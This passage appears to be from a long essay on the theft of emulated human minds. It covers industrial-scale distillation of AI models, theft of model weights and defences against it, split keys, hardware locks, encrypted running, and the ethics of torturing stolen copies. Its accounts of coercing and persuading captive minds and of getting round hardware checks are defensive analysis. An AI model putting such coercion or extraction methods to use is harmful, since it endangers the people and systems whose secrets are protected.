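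Training an em is like making a film, since the investor spends millions before earning anything. But each pirated viewing of a film costs the producer at most one ticket sale, which might never have happened anyway, while a stolen em trained as an auditor can compete for clients for years.

Software sellers can sometimes gain from piracy. Techdirt's *Study Shows Piracy Can Sometimes Be Beneficial To Markets & Consumers Alike* quotes a researcher who mentions two reasons from earlier papers: some products become more valuable as more people use them, and people who discover a product through a pirated copy may later buy the legal one. Neither helps Ruth's owner much. An auditor doesn't become more useful to one client because others have her too, and a firm that wanted the real Ruth after trying a stolen one would have to hide from her that it had held her captive.

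Courts can sometimes make the copier pay. *Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) discusses *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a company's public website and then built a competing service. Anyone could look up a single quote, but an American appeals court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and in 2024 it confirmed that taking the data this way was improper. Ruth's owner would have a simpler case, because nobody had permission to take any part of her snapshot, although Ruth, unlike a database, could object to being someone's trade secret. But a court couldn't recall the file from everyone who had downloaded it. The case also leaves open whether Compulife would have built its database if it had expected the copying.

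AI models are the closest thing today to a trained mind that rivals can copy. In *distillation*, developers train one model, usually a cheaper one, on the answers of a better one. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but doing it with a competitor's is disputed. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* describes a Reuters investigation of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, which found that Chinese industry increasingly uses the method. In 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 examples for training a model made by Alibaba. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using OpenAI's models to write training material in several languages.

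American companies say that the campaigns of 2026 were far larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It said that distillation lets a competitor acquire powerful abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. By September it had attributed another 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA have issued a warning that covers six companies and activity going back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

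Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, since it also campaigns for limits on chip exports to China. Moonshot has denied developing its models by distillation, and Mediafax cites Chinese industry sources who credit part of their progress to better algorithms. The figures for exchanges and accounts don't show how many sales Anthropic lost, so we can infer little from them about how far imitation reduces the premium.

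Imitation has not stopped American companies from training new models. Anthropic released one during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to it. As long as an imitator needs time to catch up, the owner can earn a premium on the newest version. Nobody knows how much more the companies would have invested without imitators.

They have also become more secretive, as Ruth's owner would. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract and says early evidence suggests distillers now collect 90 to 99% less data. Anonymous sources claim that the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though nobody has published technical evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict by contract the use of their models' answers to build competing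 ones. But Tiwari points out that a contract binds only the customer who signs it, so a rival can buy the answers from somebody else. Ruth's owner would have the same problem if it sold only her reports, because a rival could train another auditor or an AI model on them without stealing her.

A stolen snapshot should hurt its owner more than distillation does, because the thief has the finished auditor at once. An imitator has to collect the answers and pay for its own training and chips, and may still end up with a weaker model. The owner can try to stay ahead of the thief by running Ruth fast and teaching her more. But Hanson suggested in 1994 that minds might become less able to learn after a few hundred or thousand subjective years, and that investors would therefore train only backups saved before that age. A thief who steals one of those backups and can persuade it to study could compete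 with the owner in any skill Ruth has yet to learn.

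## How could a mind be kept from thieves, or made useless to them?

In the chapter summary that sets out his four fears, Hanson adds that "many strategies are available to avoid mind-theft". Elsewhere he expects ems to manage the security and location of their own brains and to use public-key cryptography more widely than people do now. How much these measures would help depends on whether anyone can secure a computer against a determined attacker.

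### If attackers usually win

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that whether the technology proves catastrophic depends in large part on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can stop other people from using their computers' processing time, but if that time is easy to steal, the arrival of emulated minds is more likely to destabilise relations between states.

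Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015) helps to explain why stolen processing time would matter. An em with a thousand times more computers can fill them with copies of itself, which all want the same thing and need little managing, whereas a billionaire who founds an organisation still has to lead it well. So someone who breaks into a data centre would gain a workforce along with the machines. Eckersley also thought that groups of ems with reason to fear each other might strike first, and that the attacks could escalate.

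Insecure computers let a thief steal a mind's snapshot from one machine and run it on another at somebody else's expense, so the cost of each subjective hour hardly limits him.

Whether it is safer to develop emulation openly also depends on computer security. Suppose anyone can download the software for running ems for free. A thief who has Ruth's snapshot then needs only hardware, whereas if the software were secret he would have to steal that too. If computers are secure, he can't get the snapshot, so the program is no use to him, and thousands of outsiders can look for flaws in it. If computers are hopelessly insecure, he can get the snapshot, and publishing the program gives him the software to run it. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open development because they see some arguments that computers can be secured. They also think emulation would be safer if it came soon, while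 processors are slow. That would also help against theft, because the bank would have more time to change its codes if the stolen em ran slowly.

Eckersley was gloomier about the computers people actually use. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), he believed that engineers would have to rebuild hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. Computers contain many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, which nobody has rigorously re-engineered to withstand modern attacks. This is compatible with the 2014 paper, because engineers may not yet have solved the problem when somebody scans the first human, even if they can solve it. But it means that the advice to develop emulation openly depends on how secure the hardware is.

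Better security wouldn't answer one objection to openness. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, argues that researchers can't reach whole emulations without first making partial ones, which would give dangerous capabilities to AI developers. AI could also affect theft directly. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on the forum of the science-fiction project Orion's Arm, one participant suggests that a highly competent AI would find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an upload. Such an AI could presumably also help defenders find their own weaknesses, so it isn't clear whether attackers or defenders would win.

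Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, expects early development to be open source and sees no threat of large-scale violence from it. It argues that a malicious em would "light up like a beacon" because of the power it used and the hardware it bought. That may be true of an army of ems, but a thief with one captive needs hardware for only one. If an em's power use is proportional to its speed, he can also run her at a hundredth of human speed on about a hundredth of the power, though he would wait longer for answers.

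### A mind has to be decrypted to run

The simplest defence is to encrypt every backup. A thief who copied Ruth's encrypted snapshot would have a petabyte or more of meaningless numbers unless he also had the key. Encryption protects her against lost disks and dishonest staff at the backup store, but only until the bank starts her up, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt a mind to run it.

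Other data has the same weakness. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that companies now often encrypt data while sending it but process it unencrypted on cloud servers. He thought engineers could build computers that were encrypted at every level, but nobody did because such machines are less convenient to work with. Ruth would be especially exposed, since she may be running unencrypted for twelve hours a day.

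The thief can therefore attack the running machine, or steal the encrypted file and look for the key. Open Philanthropy's August notes mention that hackers can learn about a computation from its running time, its power use and the radio signals the machine gives off, and keys can leak this way. If a machine leaked one bit per second, the thief would have the key in a little over four minutes but would need about 250 million years to get a one-petabyte snapshot. The size of a mind therefore protects it from slow leaks only if the owner also guards the encrypted copies.

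An owner can take advantage of that size by limiting how fast data can leave the building. If the bank caps outgoing traffic at one gigabit per second, Ruth's snapshot takes about three to eight months to send, which gives the bank that long to notice. The cap doesn't stop a thief who carries the data out by hand. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a story about an upload who publishes his terms of work, LoadBear's mind takes up about 100 petabytes, and a mail-order firm will post it to anyone on memory cards for about $200.

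AI companies already use some of these defences to protect their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Like a snapshot, the weights are a large, valuable file that a thief can copy without removing the original. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, described 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security. These range from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought the highest level would take years of further investment to reach. They advised companies to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems and to give fewer people access to them.

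That advice is hard to follow for an owner who makes money by hiring out thousands of copies to work on customers' machines.

RAND also recommended *confidential computing*, which uses processors that decrypt data only inside the chip and keep it encrypted in main memory. Ruth could then work on a customer's server without the customer being able to read her. But in 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere demonstrated an attack, TEE.fail, that gets secrets out of such processors using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a customer has if he runs Ruth in his own server room.

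### Splitting the key

The bank could also divide Ruth's key among several people, using a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To let any three of five holders recover the key, but no fewer, the bank picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, and gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Three points fix a parabola, so any three holders can work out the key. Two points fit parabolas that cross the axis at every possible height, so two holders together learn nothing about the key.

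Splitting the key makes theft harder, but if too many points are lost, nobody can ever start Ruth again. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of getting each holder's point, and each holder has a separate 10% chance of losing it.

| Points needed | Chance the thief gets the key | Chance the owner loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

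These figures assume that the holders fail independently. Ruth would be making a mistake if she gave the points to members of her own clan, because a thief with a copy of one member could use her to practise persuading all the others. She would probably want to choose them anyway, since Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than anyone else. Computer scientists have a similar worry about networks in which every machine runs the same software, because a single break-in may open them all. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that it was still an open question whether variety makes computers safer, but variety among the people holding parts of a key almost certainly makes the key safer.

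A split key does not protect Ruth while she is awake, because once three holders have started her, her whole mind is unencrypted in one machine's memory.

### Locks in the hardware

Hanson expects ems to run on specialised hardware. Its manufacturers could build in a check that lets a machine start a mind only if the mind's file carries a valid signature from whoever licenses copies. A thief then couldn't simply rent or hijack machines to run Ruth. The check would also remove much of the danger that Eckersley and Sandberg see in stolen processing time.

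The thief would need a machine without the check. In the May notes, Eckersley discussed a similar idea, a code for shutting down military drones by radio, and thought the drone's operator could probably disable it. Even if engineers built it into the hardware, the operator could short a fuse or wrap the antenna in aluminium foil. A thief needs only one altered machine to interrogate Ruth, but would have to alter a great many to run a million auditors. So the check works much better against mass slavery than against the theft of secrets. It also gives the licensing body power over which minds may exist, and a thief who stole that body's signing key could approve any captive he liked.

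A snapshot could also be tied to one particular chip. Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), a newsletter by an amateur with a modest computing education, passes on a suggestion to use *physically uncloneable functions*. These rely on tiny manufacturing variations that make each chip respond to a signal slightly differently. If the key to Ruth's snapshot comes from one chip's response, the file is useless anywhere else, and the thief has to steal the chip too. But Ruth would die if the chip burned out. To avoid this, the bank would need a trusted way to move her to a new one, and the thief could attack that instead.

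A machine could also erase Ruth if somebody tampered with it. Wiping a petabyte takes time, but destroying the encryption key is instant and has the same effect. This could work well against a burglar who carries off the whole machine. It can't protect a snapshot he has already copied, because a file does nothing until somebody runs it. If the snapshot contains an instruction to wipe itself, the thief can keep a spare on a disconnected disk and take his time looking for the instruction. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide, but if a captive managed to end herself, the thief would lose only the work he had done since his last snapshot. False alarms would also frighten an em. To survive one, Ruth would want a recent backup somewhere else, and a thief could steal that too.

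### Running a mind without decrypting it

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. In an example from someone Dragonsphere Report consulted, a user encrypts 4 and 5, a computer adds the encrypted versions, and the user decrypts the result to get 9. The computer never holds any of the three numbers unencrypted. In principle, somebody could run all of Ruth this way on a machine that never held her unencrypted mind.

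The same person had written a prototype of an encrypted neural network for the American defence department. He complained that the method either restricts which calculations are possible or "takes a million years". Researchers have since made it much faster, but in the mid-2020s it was still typically thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. If encryption made computing 10,000 times slower, hardware that could otherwise run Ruth at a thousand times human speed would run her at a tenth of human speed.

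Hanson's figures for em wages show how much cheaper encrypted running would have to get. If most em work sells for no more than about four times what it costs to run the worker, encryption that more than quadruples that cost would use up everything an ordinary em earns. Even an expert whose work sells for twenty times her running cost could afford only a twentyfold increase. Encrypted running might suit a rich retiree who is happy to live slowly, but it would suit hardly any em with a job.

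It would also leave a stolen mind open to torture, one of the worst dangers. In the usual public-key version, anyone can encrypt what goes in, but only the holder of the secret key can read what comes out. Someone who stole an encrypted Ruth, along with the public data needed to run her, would learn none of the bank's secrets and couldn't sell her work. But he could feed her a scene of torture and run it, even though he couldn't see how she reacted. That would be enough for somebody who hates her, and he could still demand a ransom from her family.

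### Giving the thief less to find

All these defences can fail, so it would help if a stolen Ruth knew very little. Hanson expects ems to use spurs to protect privacy in auditing, counselling and police work. Ruth could make a spur that reads a client's accounts, writes its opinion and ends within the hour. If the bank made her last backup before the spur began, no backup would contain anything the client told her, and a thief would have to copy the spur during that hour to get it.

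The bank loses experience this way, since a spur's memories disappear with it. Ruth can't betray clients she doesn't remember, but she also can't notice that one of them told her a different story last year. The bank might use spurs for the most sensitive accounts and let her remember the rest.

Changing the vault code can also help the bank discover a theft. Suppose the bank backs Ruth up every evening and gives her a new code every morning. A copy started from last night's backup will then know only the old code. If the bank keeps a record of old codes and somebody tries one, it learns that a backup has been stolen and from which night. Ruth will sometimes type yesterday's code out of habit, so the bank should check with her first. A careful thief might ask the copy how often the codes change and avoid the alarm by not trying a stale one, but then he gets nothing from the vault.

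The free Ruth can make herself harder to manipulate by hanging up when a supplier calls with an urgent story and calling back on a number she already had. The bank can also require a second signature for every large payment. In the earlier model of persuasion, the best of a thousand approaches tested on a very good copy worked on Ruth 81% of the time, and an untested approach worked 2% of the time. A thief with a copy of Ruth but not of the second signatory would have about a 1.6% chance of persuading both, and a thief with copies of both would have about a 66% chance. Both chances are higher if Ruth, once persuaded, helps to persuade her colleague. The bank should therefore store the two people's backups separately and choose signatories from different clans. That may be hard, because Hanson expects most wages to go to only 1,000 clans.

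### When a captive thinks it is a test

Hanson expects staged loyalty tests, and these give Ruth a reason to keep quiet whenever something strange happens. A stolen copy has the same reason, so the bank's tests might protect its secrets even after a theft.

How well this works depends on what the thief threatens. Let *t* be the chance, in the captive's own opinion, that it is in a test. Failing a test would cost it *A*, perhaps in lost work for Ruth and her future copies. If it is really a captive, refusing to talk will cost it *B*. Leaving aside any loyalty it would feel anyway, it has a reason to stay silent if

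*tA* > (1 − *t*)*B*.

If the thief only offers a bribe, *B* is the bribe's value to the captive. When the bribe matters a tenth as much as passing the test, the captive should refuse if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is above about 9%. If the thief threatens pain ten times as bad as failing, the captive should refuse only if it thinks that chance is above about 91%.

It is unlikely to stay that sure once the pain starts. No decent employer would torture its staff to check their loyalty, so torture is strong evidence that this is not a test. The bank could keep Ruth unsure only by sometimes torturing her itself, and then she would need protection from the bank. Loyalty tests are therefore a good defence against bribes and people posing as managers, but a poor one against torture.

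How well tests protect Ruth also depends on how many copies of her a thief would run. Suppose the bank will stage 50 bribe offers during her career, and there is a 1% chance that somebody steals her. If a thief would put ten copies through such an offer, the expected number of captive Ruths facing one is 0.1. If he would use 10,000 copies, it is 100. A Ruth who is offered a bribe might reason that she is equally likely to be any of these Ruths, though philosophers dispute this rule. By that rule, she should be 99.8% sure that the offer is a test in the first case, but should put the chance at only one in three in the second. Tests therefore protect her best when thieves are rare or can run only a few copies.

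A thief could also exploit her suspicion. After she refuses the bribe, he might have her manager appear, congratulate her on passing the test, and ask her to type her code to log out. The bank could tell staff that no test ends with a request for a code. They would then have to withhold their codes even if a real emergency came straight after a real test, which might eventually happen.

### Conditions that hold in any setting

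A mind can also decide how to behave without first working out where it is. LoadBear's published terms require uncensored contact with at least one of several named outsiders, including the Government of Canada and a network of his own copies. Resetting him requires his consent. If the person running him prevents contact, he considers himself freed and will probably look for another server to move to. The terms apply to every copy, whether a lawful employer or a criminal started it.

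The escape plan is optimistic, since a careful thief wouldn't connect the machine to anything. LoadBear takes a different precaution and gives his starting mind away. He wants as many backups as possible so that nobody can delete him for good, and this also leaves a thief with nothing rare to sell. Giving copies away suits someone with ordinary skills and no employer's secrets, but a bank could hardly let Ruth do it.

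### The safe

Hanson's "safe" is a sealed computer that uses the same powers as a mind thief, but with everyone's permission. Suppose a company wants a loan from Ruth's bank on the strength of a secret invention, which the bank insists on seeing and the company won't show. Ruth and the inventor each put a copy of themselves into the safe. The inventor's copy explains the invention, and Ruth's copy asks whatever it likes and decides whether the loan is sound. The safe lets out only one bit, yes or no, and both copies are erased along with everything they know. The bank gets the judgment of someone who reasons as Ruth does, without learning the company's secret.

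A one-bit limit is strict, but it applies to each use, so leaks can add up. A six-digit code has a million possible values, or just under 20 bits, so a dishonest copy could leak the whole code in 20 visits by answering yes or no to match each of its binary digits. A copy could leak more through the time it takes to reply. The company should therefore insist that the question is fixed beforehand, the answer is released at a set time, and the same secret isn't entered repeatedly.

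Ruth has to worry about what happens to her copy inside the safe. The inventor could show it forged documents, or give it a speech he has practised on another copy of her, and Ruth would see only its yes. It would help if the safe also held outside records, so that her copy could check his claims instead of relying on his word.

Hanson also suggests that leaders could use safes to reassure distrustful citizens, and that police spurs in safes could read private files and report only the crimes they find. If Ruth's copies did their audits in a safe, the client couldn't keep them or lose secrets to them. But both sides would have to trust whoever built the safe, because a dishonest builder could copy everyone who went in, along with their secrets.

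## Who is wronged when a stolen copy suffers, and is the risk a reason never to be copied?

If every defence fails and a thief mistreats a captive copy of Ruth, the free Ruth feels nothing and may never find out. The thief may still have hurt someone other than Ruth. Much depends on whether the copy can suffer, whether it is Ruth, and whether Ruth has a selfish reason to fear what happens to it.

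If the copy can suffer, the thief wrongs it by making it suffer, whether or not it is Ruth. An identical twin is a different person from her sister, but a man who tortures the twin still wrongs her. Even if computers can never be conscious, the thief has wronged Ruth and the bank by taking their secrets.

### Can a copy suffer?

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts biological theorists, who hold that only a living thing can be conscious, with functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another. On the functionalist view, which Chalmers leans towards, a computer organised like a brain can be conscious too. He admits that nobody knows how silicon could be conscious, but points out that the same is true of neurons.

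In Chalmers's main argument, surgeons replace a woman's neurons, one at a time, with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, so she goes on saying that she sees colours and feels pain. If her experience has gone by the time the last neuron is replaced, it must have disappeared suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none, which is hard to believe. If it disappeared gradually, then at some stage she saw only in grey, for example, while sincerely insisting that the colours were as bright as ever. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that her experience never faded. A good emulation has the same organisation as her final, all-chip brain, so it should be conscious too.

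The argument assumes that chips can reproduce everything neurons do. It also relies on the intuition that someone could hardly lose most of her experience without noticing. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, finds such a loss easier to believe. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to discover what they have lost when they fail at something they used to do well. Someone whose chips took over every task would never fail, so she might never discover the loss.

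Agar takes his doubts about conscious computers from John Searle, who imagined himself in a closed room, answering notes in Chinese by looking up the symbols in a rule book. The people outside would think he understood Chinese, though he wouldn't understand a word. Searle concluded that a computer, which also follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand anything, however good its answers are. If he is right, a stolen copy's pleas for mercy are not evidence that it is suffering.

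Sceptics about conscious emulations object that a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Chalmers replies that wetness depends on what a thing is made of, while other properties depend only on its organisation. A simulated computer, for example, really is a computer. He thinks consciousness also depends only on organisation, while the sceptics think it depends on the material. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the hardware, so an ordinary computer could have almost none even while running a perfect emulation. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) reject that theory in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* because it separates consciousness from the mental functions that lead people to talk about it. They tentatively propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation would be conscious.

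Nobody has a test that could settle whether an emulated mind can suffer. Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) suggests assuming that an emulation could have every mental property the original had, and treating it accordingly. If the assumption is wrong, we waste a little effort being kind to a program that feels nothing, which is far less bad than torturing one that is conscious. Sandberg was writing about laboratories, where researchers could give an emulated animal perfect painkillers with no side effects. A thief won't follow the rule, but the police could when they decide how hard to look for a stolen copy. Uncertainty doesn't excuse the thief much either. If there is a 20% chance that no computer can suffer, and a thief tortures a thousand copies, the expected number of victims is still 800.

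### Is the captive Ruth?

Chalmers imagines a machine that copies Dave's brain into a computer without damaging the brain, so that there is now a biological BioDave and a digital DigiDave. The natural view is that BioDave is Dave and keeps his friends and possessions, while DigiDave has some rights but no claim to those friends and possessions. This fits biological theories of identity, on which a person survives only if the brain or body does. Psychological theories require the right sort of continuity of memory and character, which DigiDave also has. "Closest continuer" theories identify Dave with whichever successor is most closely related to him, so DigiDave would be Dave only if BioDave had died.

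Chalmers thinks the best defence of uploading treats it as one person dividing into two. Derek Parfit argued that someone who divides this way is identical to neither of the resulting people but survives, in the sense that matters, as both. Chalmers is inclined to agree that uploading can be survival, though he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to do it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, just over half said that replacing a brain with a digital emulation was death, and a little over a quarter said it was survival.

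Ruth's case is different because she is already an em. BioDave still has his original brain, but free Ruth and captive Ruth are both programs that continue from the same saved state. If the bank moved free Ruth to a new machine on the night of the theft, it is hard to see why the original Ruth would survive as her but not as the captive. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, defends the view that people can survive having their brains gradually replaced but not being scanned and copied. If copying an em's file counts as scanning and copying, the captive is a new person with Ruth's memories, and so is free Ruth after each such move. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is something abstract, like a novel rather than one printed copy of it. If minds are abstract in this way, there could be many instances of Ruth, and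 the captive would be one of them.

A copy's identity matters more to what it can claim after a rescue than to whether torturing it is wrong. If the police free a thousand captive copies of Ruth, they will all remember the same flat and the same husband, but they can't all go home to them. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might also have to limit the political power of copies made illegally in large numbers. Otherwise a party could win an election by illegally copying people who would vote for it. Such a limit would be hard on the captives, who did not choose to be created.

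A thief can also wrong a captive that doesn't suffer, such as a copy of Ruth that spends a pleasant afternoon checking invoices in a false office. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put a mind capable of informed consent to work without that consent. They add that consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, as a thief does when he tries a thousand opening speeches to find the one that makes her willing.

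### What Ruth has to fear for herself

Suppose the thief stole Wednesday evening's backup. On Thursday, Ruth has no selfish reason to fear what happens to the captive, because the two have separated and she will never feel what it feels. She may still be horrified for its sake, as she would be for a sister's. On Wednesday morning her position was different, because two people would soon remember being her, and one of them would wake on the thief's machine. If Parfit is right, she had as much reason then to dread the captive's Thursday as to look forward to her own, but if the captive is simply a new person, she had no selfish reason to dread it.

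On Parfit's view, a selfish em should therefore worry less about the backups thieves already have than about the next one she makes. She might skip a backup when she expects an attack, but then a hardware fault could make her lose the whole day, or her life if she had no earlier backup.

### A thousand captives

Bostrom and Shulman hold that the quantity of conscious experience depends on the number of copies, how often an experience is repeated, and its subjective duration (clock time multiplied by running speed). Two runs of the same program contain "twice as much" experience as one. Running the program twice as fast doesn't change the amount, because the mind still lives through all of it. The thief's bill depends on the same total of subjective hours, so a thief who can afford 10,000 hours can inflict 10,000 hours of pain, however he divides them up.

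Agar wonders whether thoughts above a certain speed would be too brief to be conscious, since the brain does many of its fastest jobs unconsciously, such as working out where a tennis ball will land. If so, a captive run at a thousand times human speed might feel nothing. But the captive would go through the same steps of calculation as at ordinary speed and say the same things about its pain, so a functionalist has no reason to think that running it faster would stop the pain.

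Exact repetition is a harder case. If the thief restarts a captive under identical conditions, it has exactly the same thoughts again. In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom compared two views of such cases. On the *duplication* view, a thousand identical runs contain a thousand experiences. On the *unification* view, they contain a single experience that occurs in a thousand places.

| What the thief runs | Hours of pain if identical runs add up | Hours of pain if they don't |
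|---|---|---|
| One copy for an hour | 1 | 1 |
| The same hour 1,000 times, identical in every detail | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 copies for an hour, each in a different setting | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| One copy at 1,000 times human speed for an hour by the clock | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Bostrom favoured duplication, the view that identical experiences count separately. In a large enough universe, every experience a human could have probably already occurs somewhere. If identical experiences didn't count separately, a torturer would add nothing to the pain in the world, which is very hard to accept.

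Few thieves would have a reason to run exact repeats, since the captive would only say the same things again. An exception might be a thief who is training a decoder on the captive's brain activity. If he replays one frightened minute 10,000 times, and the suffering in identical runs adds up, he has caused about a week of fear, perhaps without thinking of himself as a torturer. He could avoid this by recording every neuron during the first run.

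The same total hours of suffering need not be equally bad when they are divided differently among captives. A single captive that spends fourteen months in pain learns to dread each morning and may lose all hope. Ten thousand captives held in pain for an hour each suffer for about the same total time, and there are more victims, but none is held long enough to develop that dread or despair.

### Does a reset undo the harm?

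A reset removes the captive's memory of the pain and any lasting trauma, but the captive was still in pain. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a patient who wakes in hospital and can't remember whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or is due to have one hour of it today. Most people in his place would hope it was yesterday. They would still think the ten hours had been terrible for the patient, even though he has forgotten them.

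Resetting a captive also erases everything it has experienced since its snapshot. After three weeks, this includes thoughts, and perhaps a friendship with its questioner, that exist nowhere else. Losing an hour this way may be no worse than forgetting it, but resetting a captive after ten years of forced labour looks much more like killing someone.

Counting hours can also miss some of the harm. If a thief starts a hundred copies from the exhausted state of one captive, only that captive lived through the sleepless hours. But all hundred copies wake up exhausted and frightened, so the thief has done far more damage than if he had never copied the captive.

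### What the law offers now

A copy currently has almost no legal protection. The UN Convention against Torture (1984) defines torture as severe pain that someone deliberately inflicts on a "person" with at least the acquiescence of an official. The convention would not cover a private thief even if a court accepted that the copy was a person. Laws against assault and kidnapping do apply to private criminals, but legislators wrote them to protect human beings.

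An original who is a living human has more legal protection. The European Union's data protection law gives people rights over data about them, which would presumably include a scan of their brain. In 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data, which is roughly what a device measures from someone's nervous system. These rules mainly bind organisations that handle data openly. Trade-secret law would let the owner of a stolen mind sue for damages, but it treats the mind as property. Ruth, who is an em, might have no rights of her own under any of these laws.

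Lawmakers in some American states want to rule out such rights altogether. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. A 2025 Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them personhood, and a 2026 Oklahoma bill has a similar aim. The Ohio bill's definition of AI includes software that simulates humanlike thinking, so it would probably cover an emulation.

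Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking, and that such minds may need something like child protective services. Inspectors would have to look inside private computers. Like Hanson's police spurs, they could be digital minds that report only the crimes they find.

### If the risk never goes away

One bleak argument against being copied is that an emulation could live for thousands of years. Given enough time, a sadist will almost certainly obtain a copy of any uploaded mind, and can then run as many captive copies as he can afford. On this argument, anyone who expects uploading to become possible should have their brain destroyed before somebody can scan it.

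The argument holds if the risk is constant. If the chance of falling to a sadist is 0.1% every year, the chance that it happens within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Over 10,000 years it is more than 99.99%. But if security improves so that the yearly risk falls by 1% of its value each year, the cumulative chance never reaches 10%. For small independent risks, the chance that it ever happens is about 1 − *e*^(−*S*), where *S* is the sum of the yearly risks. This chance approaches certainty only if *S* grows without limit.

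| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 9.5% | 63% | certain |
| Falls by 0.1% each year | 9.1% | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by 1% each year | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% divided by the number of years so far | 0.5% | 0.7% | certain |

"Almost certain, given enough time" can mean very little. At the rate in the last row, the chance would take about 10^434 years to reach 63%.

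Nobody knows whether the risk would fall over time. The bank can improve its security, but that doesn't protect a snapshot already in a stranger's collection, and the stranger's heirs may be crueller than he was. If the risk does fall, most of the danger comes early. If it fell by 1% a year, someone who waited a hundred years to be scanned would face a total risk of 3.6%, compared with 9.5% for someone scanned today. A person could in principle wait that long by having their brain preserved, if preservation works.

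An em's risk can depend more on how many copies it has than on how long it lives. If each of Ruth's 10,000 working copies separately ran a 0.1% risk each year, a sadist would almost certainly get at least one of them within a year. A retired em with one backup could face less risk over centuries than a popular auditor faces in a week.

Hanson's reply is that torture isn't usually profitable, so most em experience won't be torture even if a few rich sadists pay for a lot of it. Someone who objects to the total amount of suffering, rather than its share of all experience, would have to object to any growing civilisation. That torture would be a small share is some comfort about the em world as a whole, but none to a captive. A sadist also wouldn't have to be rich if ems ever ran on as little power as a human brain, about 20 watts. The electricity an American home uses would then keep some sixty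 captives running day and night.

Someone who accepts the argument can refuse copying only for themselves. It doesn't give anyone the right to destroy another person's brain, because that person may prefer to take the risk.

### Agar's wager

Agar thinks it would be imprudent to upload even if there were no thieves. His argument, "Searle's Wager", is modeled on Pascal's argument for betting on God. Suppose that uploading destroys the brain. If the futurist Ray Kurzweil is right that computers can be conscious, the person who uploads lives on with a much better mind. If Searle is right, that person dies and an unconscious machine takes their place. Someone who refuses to upload lives either way. Agar contends that a 20% doubt about Kurzweil's view, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

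His argument requires the possible loss from uploading to be large and the gain to be modest. He expects medicine to extend human lives greatly before anyone can upload, so few candidates will be dying anyway and most will have many years to lose. To argue that the gain is modest, he compares a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people prefer the first because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Likewise, he argues, enhancements that leave the brain in place would satisfy most of the wishes that draw people to uploading.

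Levy (2011), in *Searle's Wager*, criticised an earlier version of the argument from Agar's 2010 book, in which any chance of death above zero seemed to be enough reason not to upload. He objected that far too many actions carry some chance of death, and that uploading is probably less likely to be fatal than Agar thinks. John Danaher's account of the debate, on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website, gives two of Levy's examples: crossing the road, and the brain implants that Agar himself seems to accept, which might also end consciousness.

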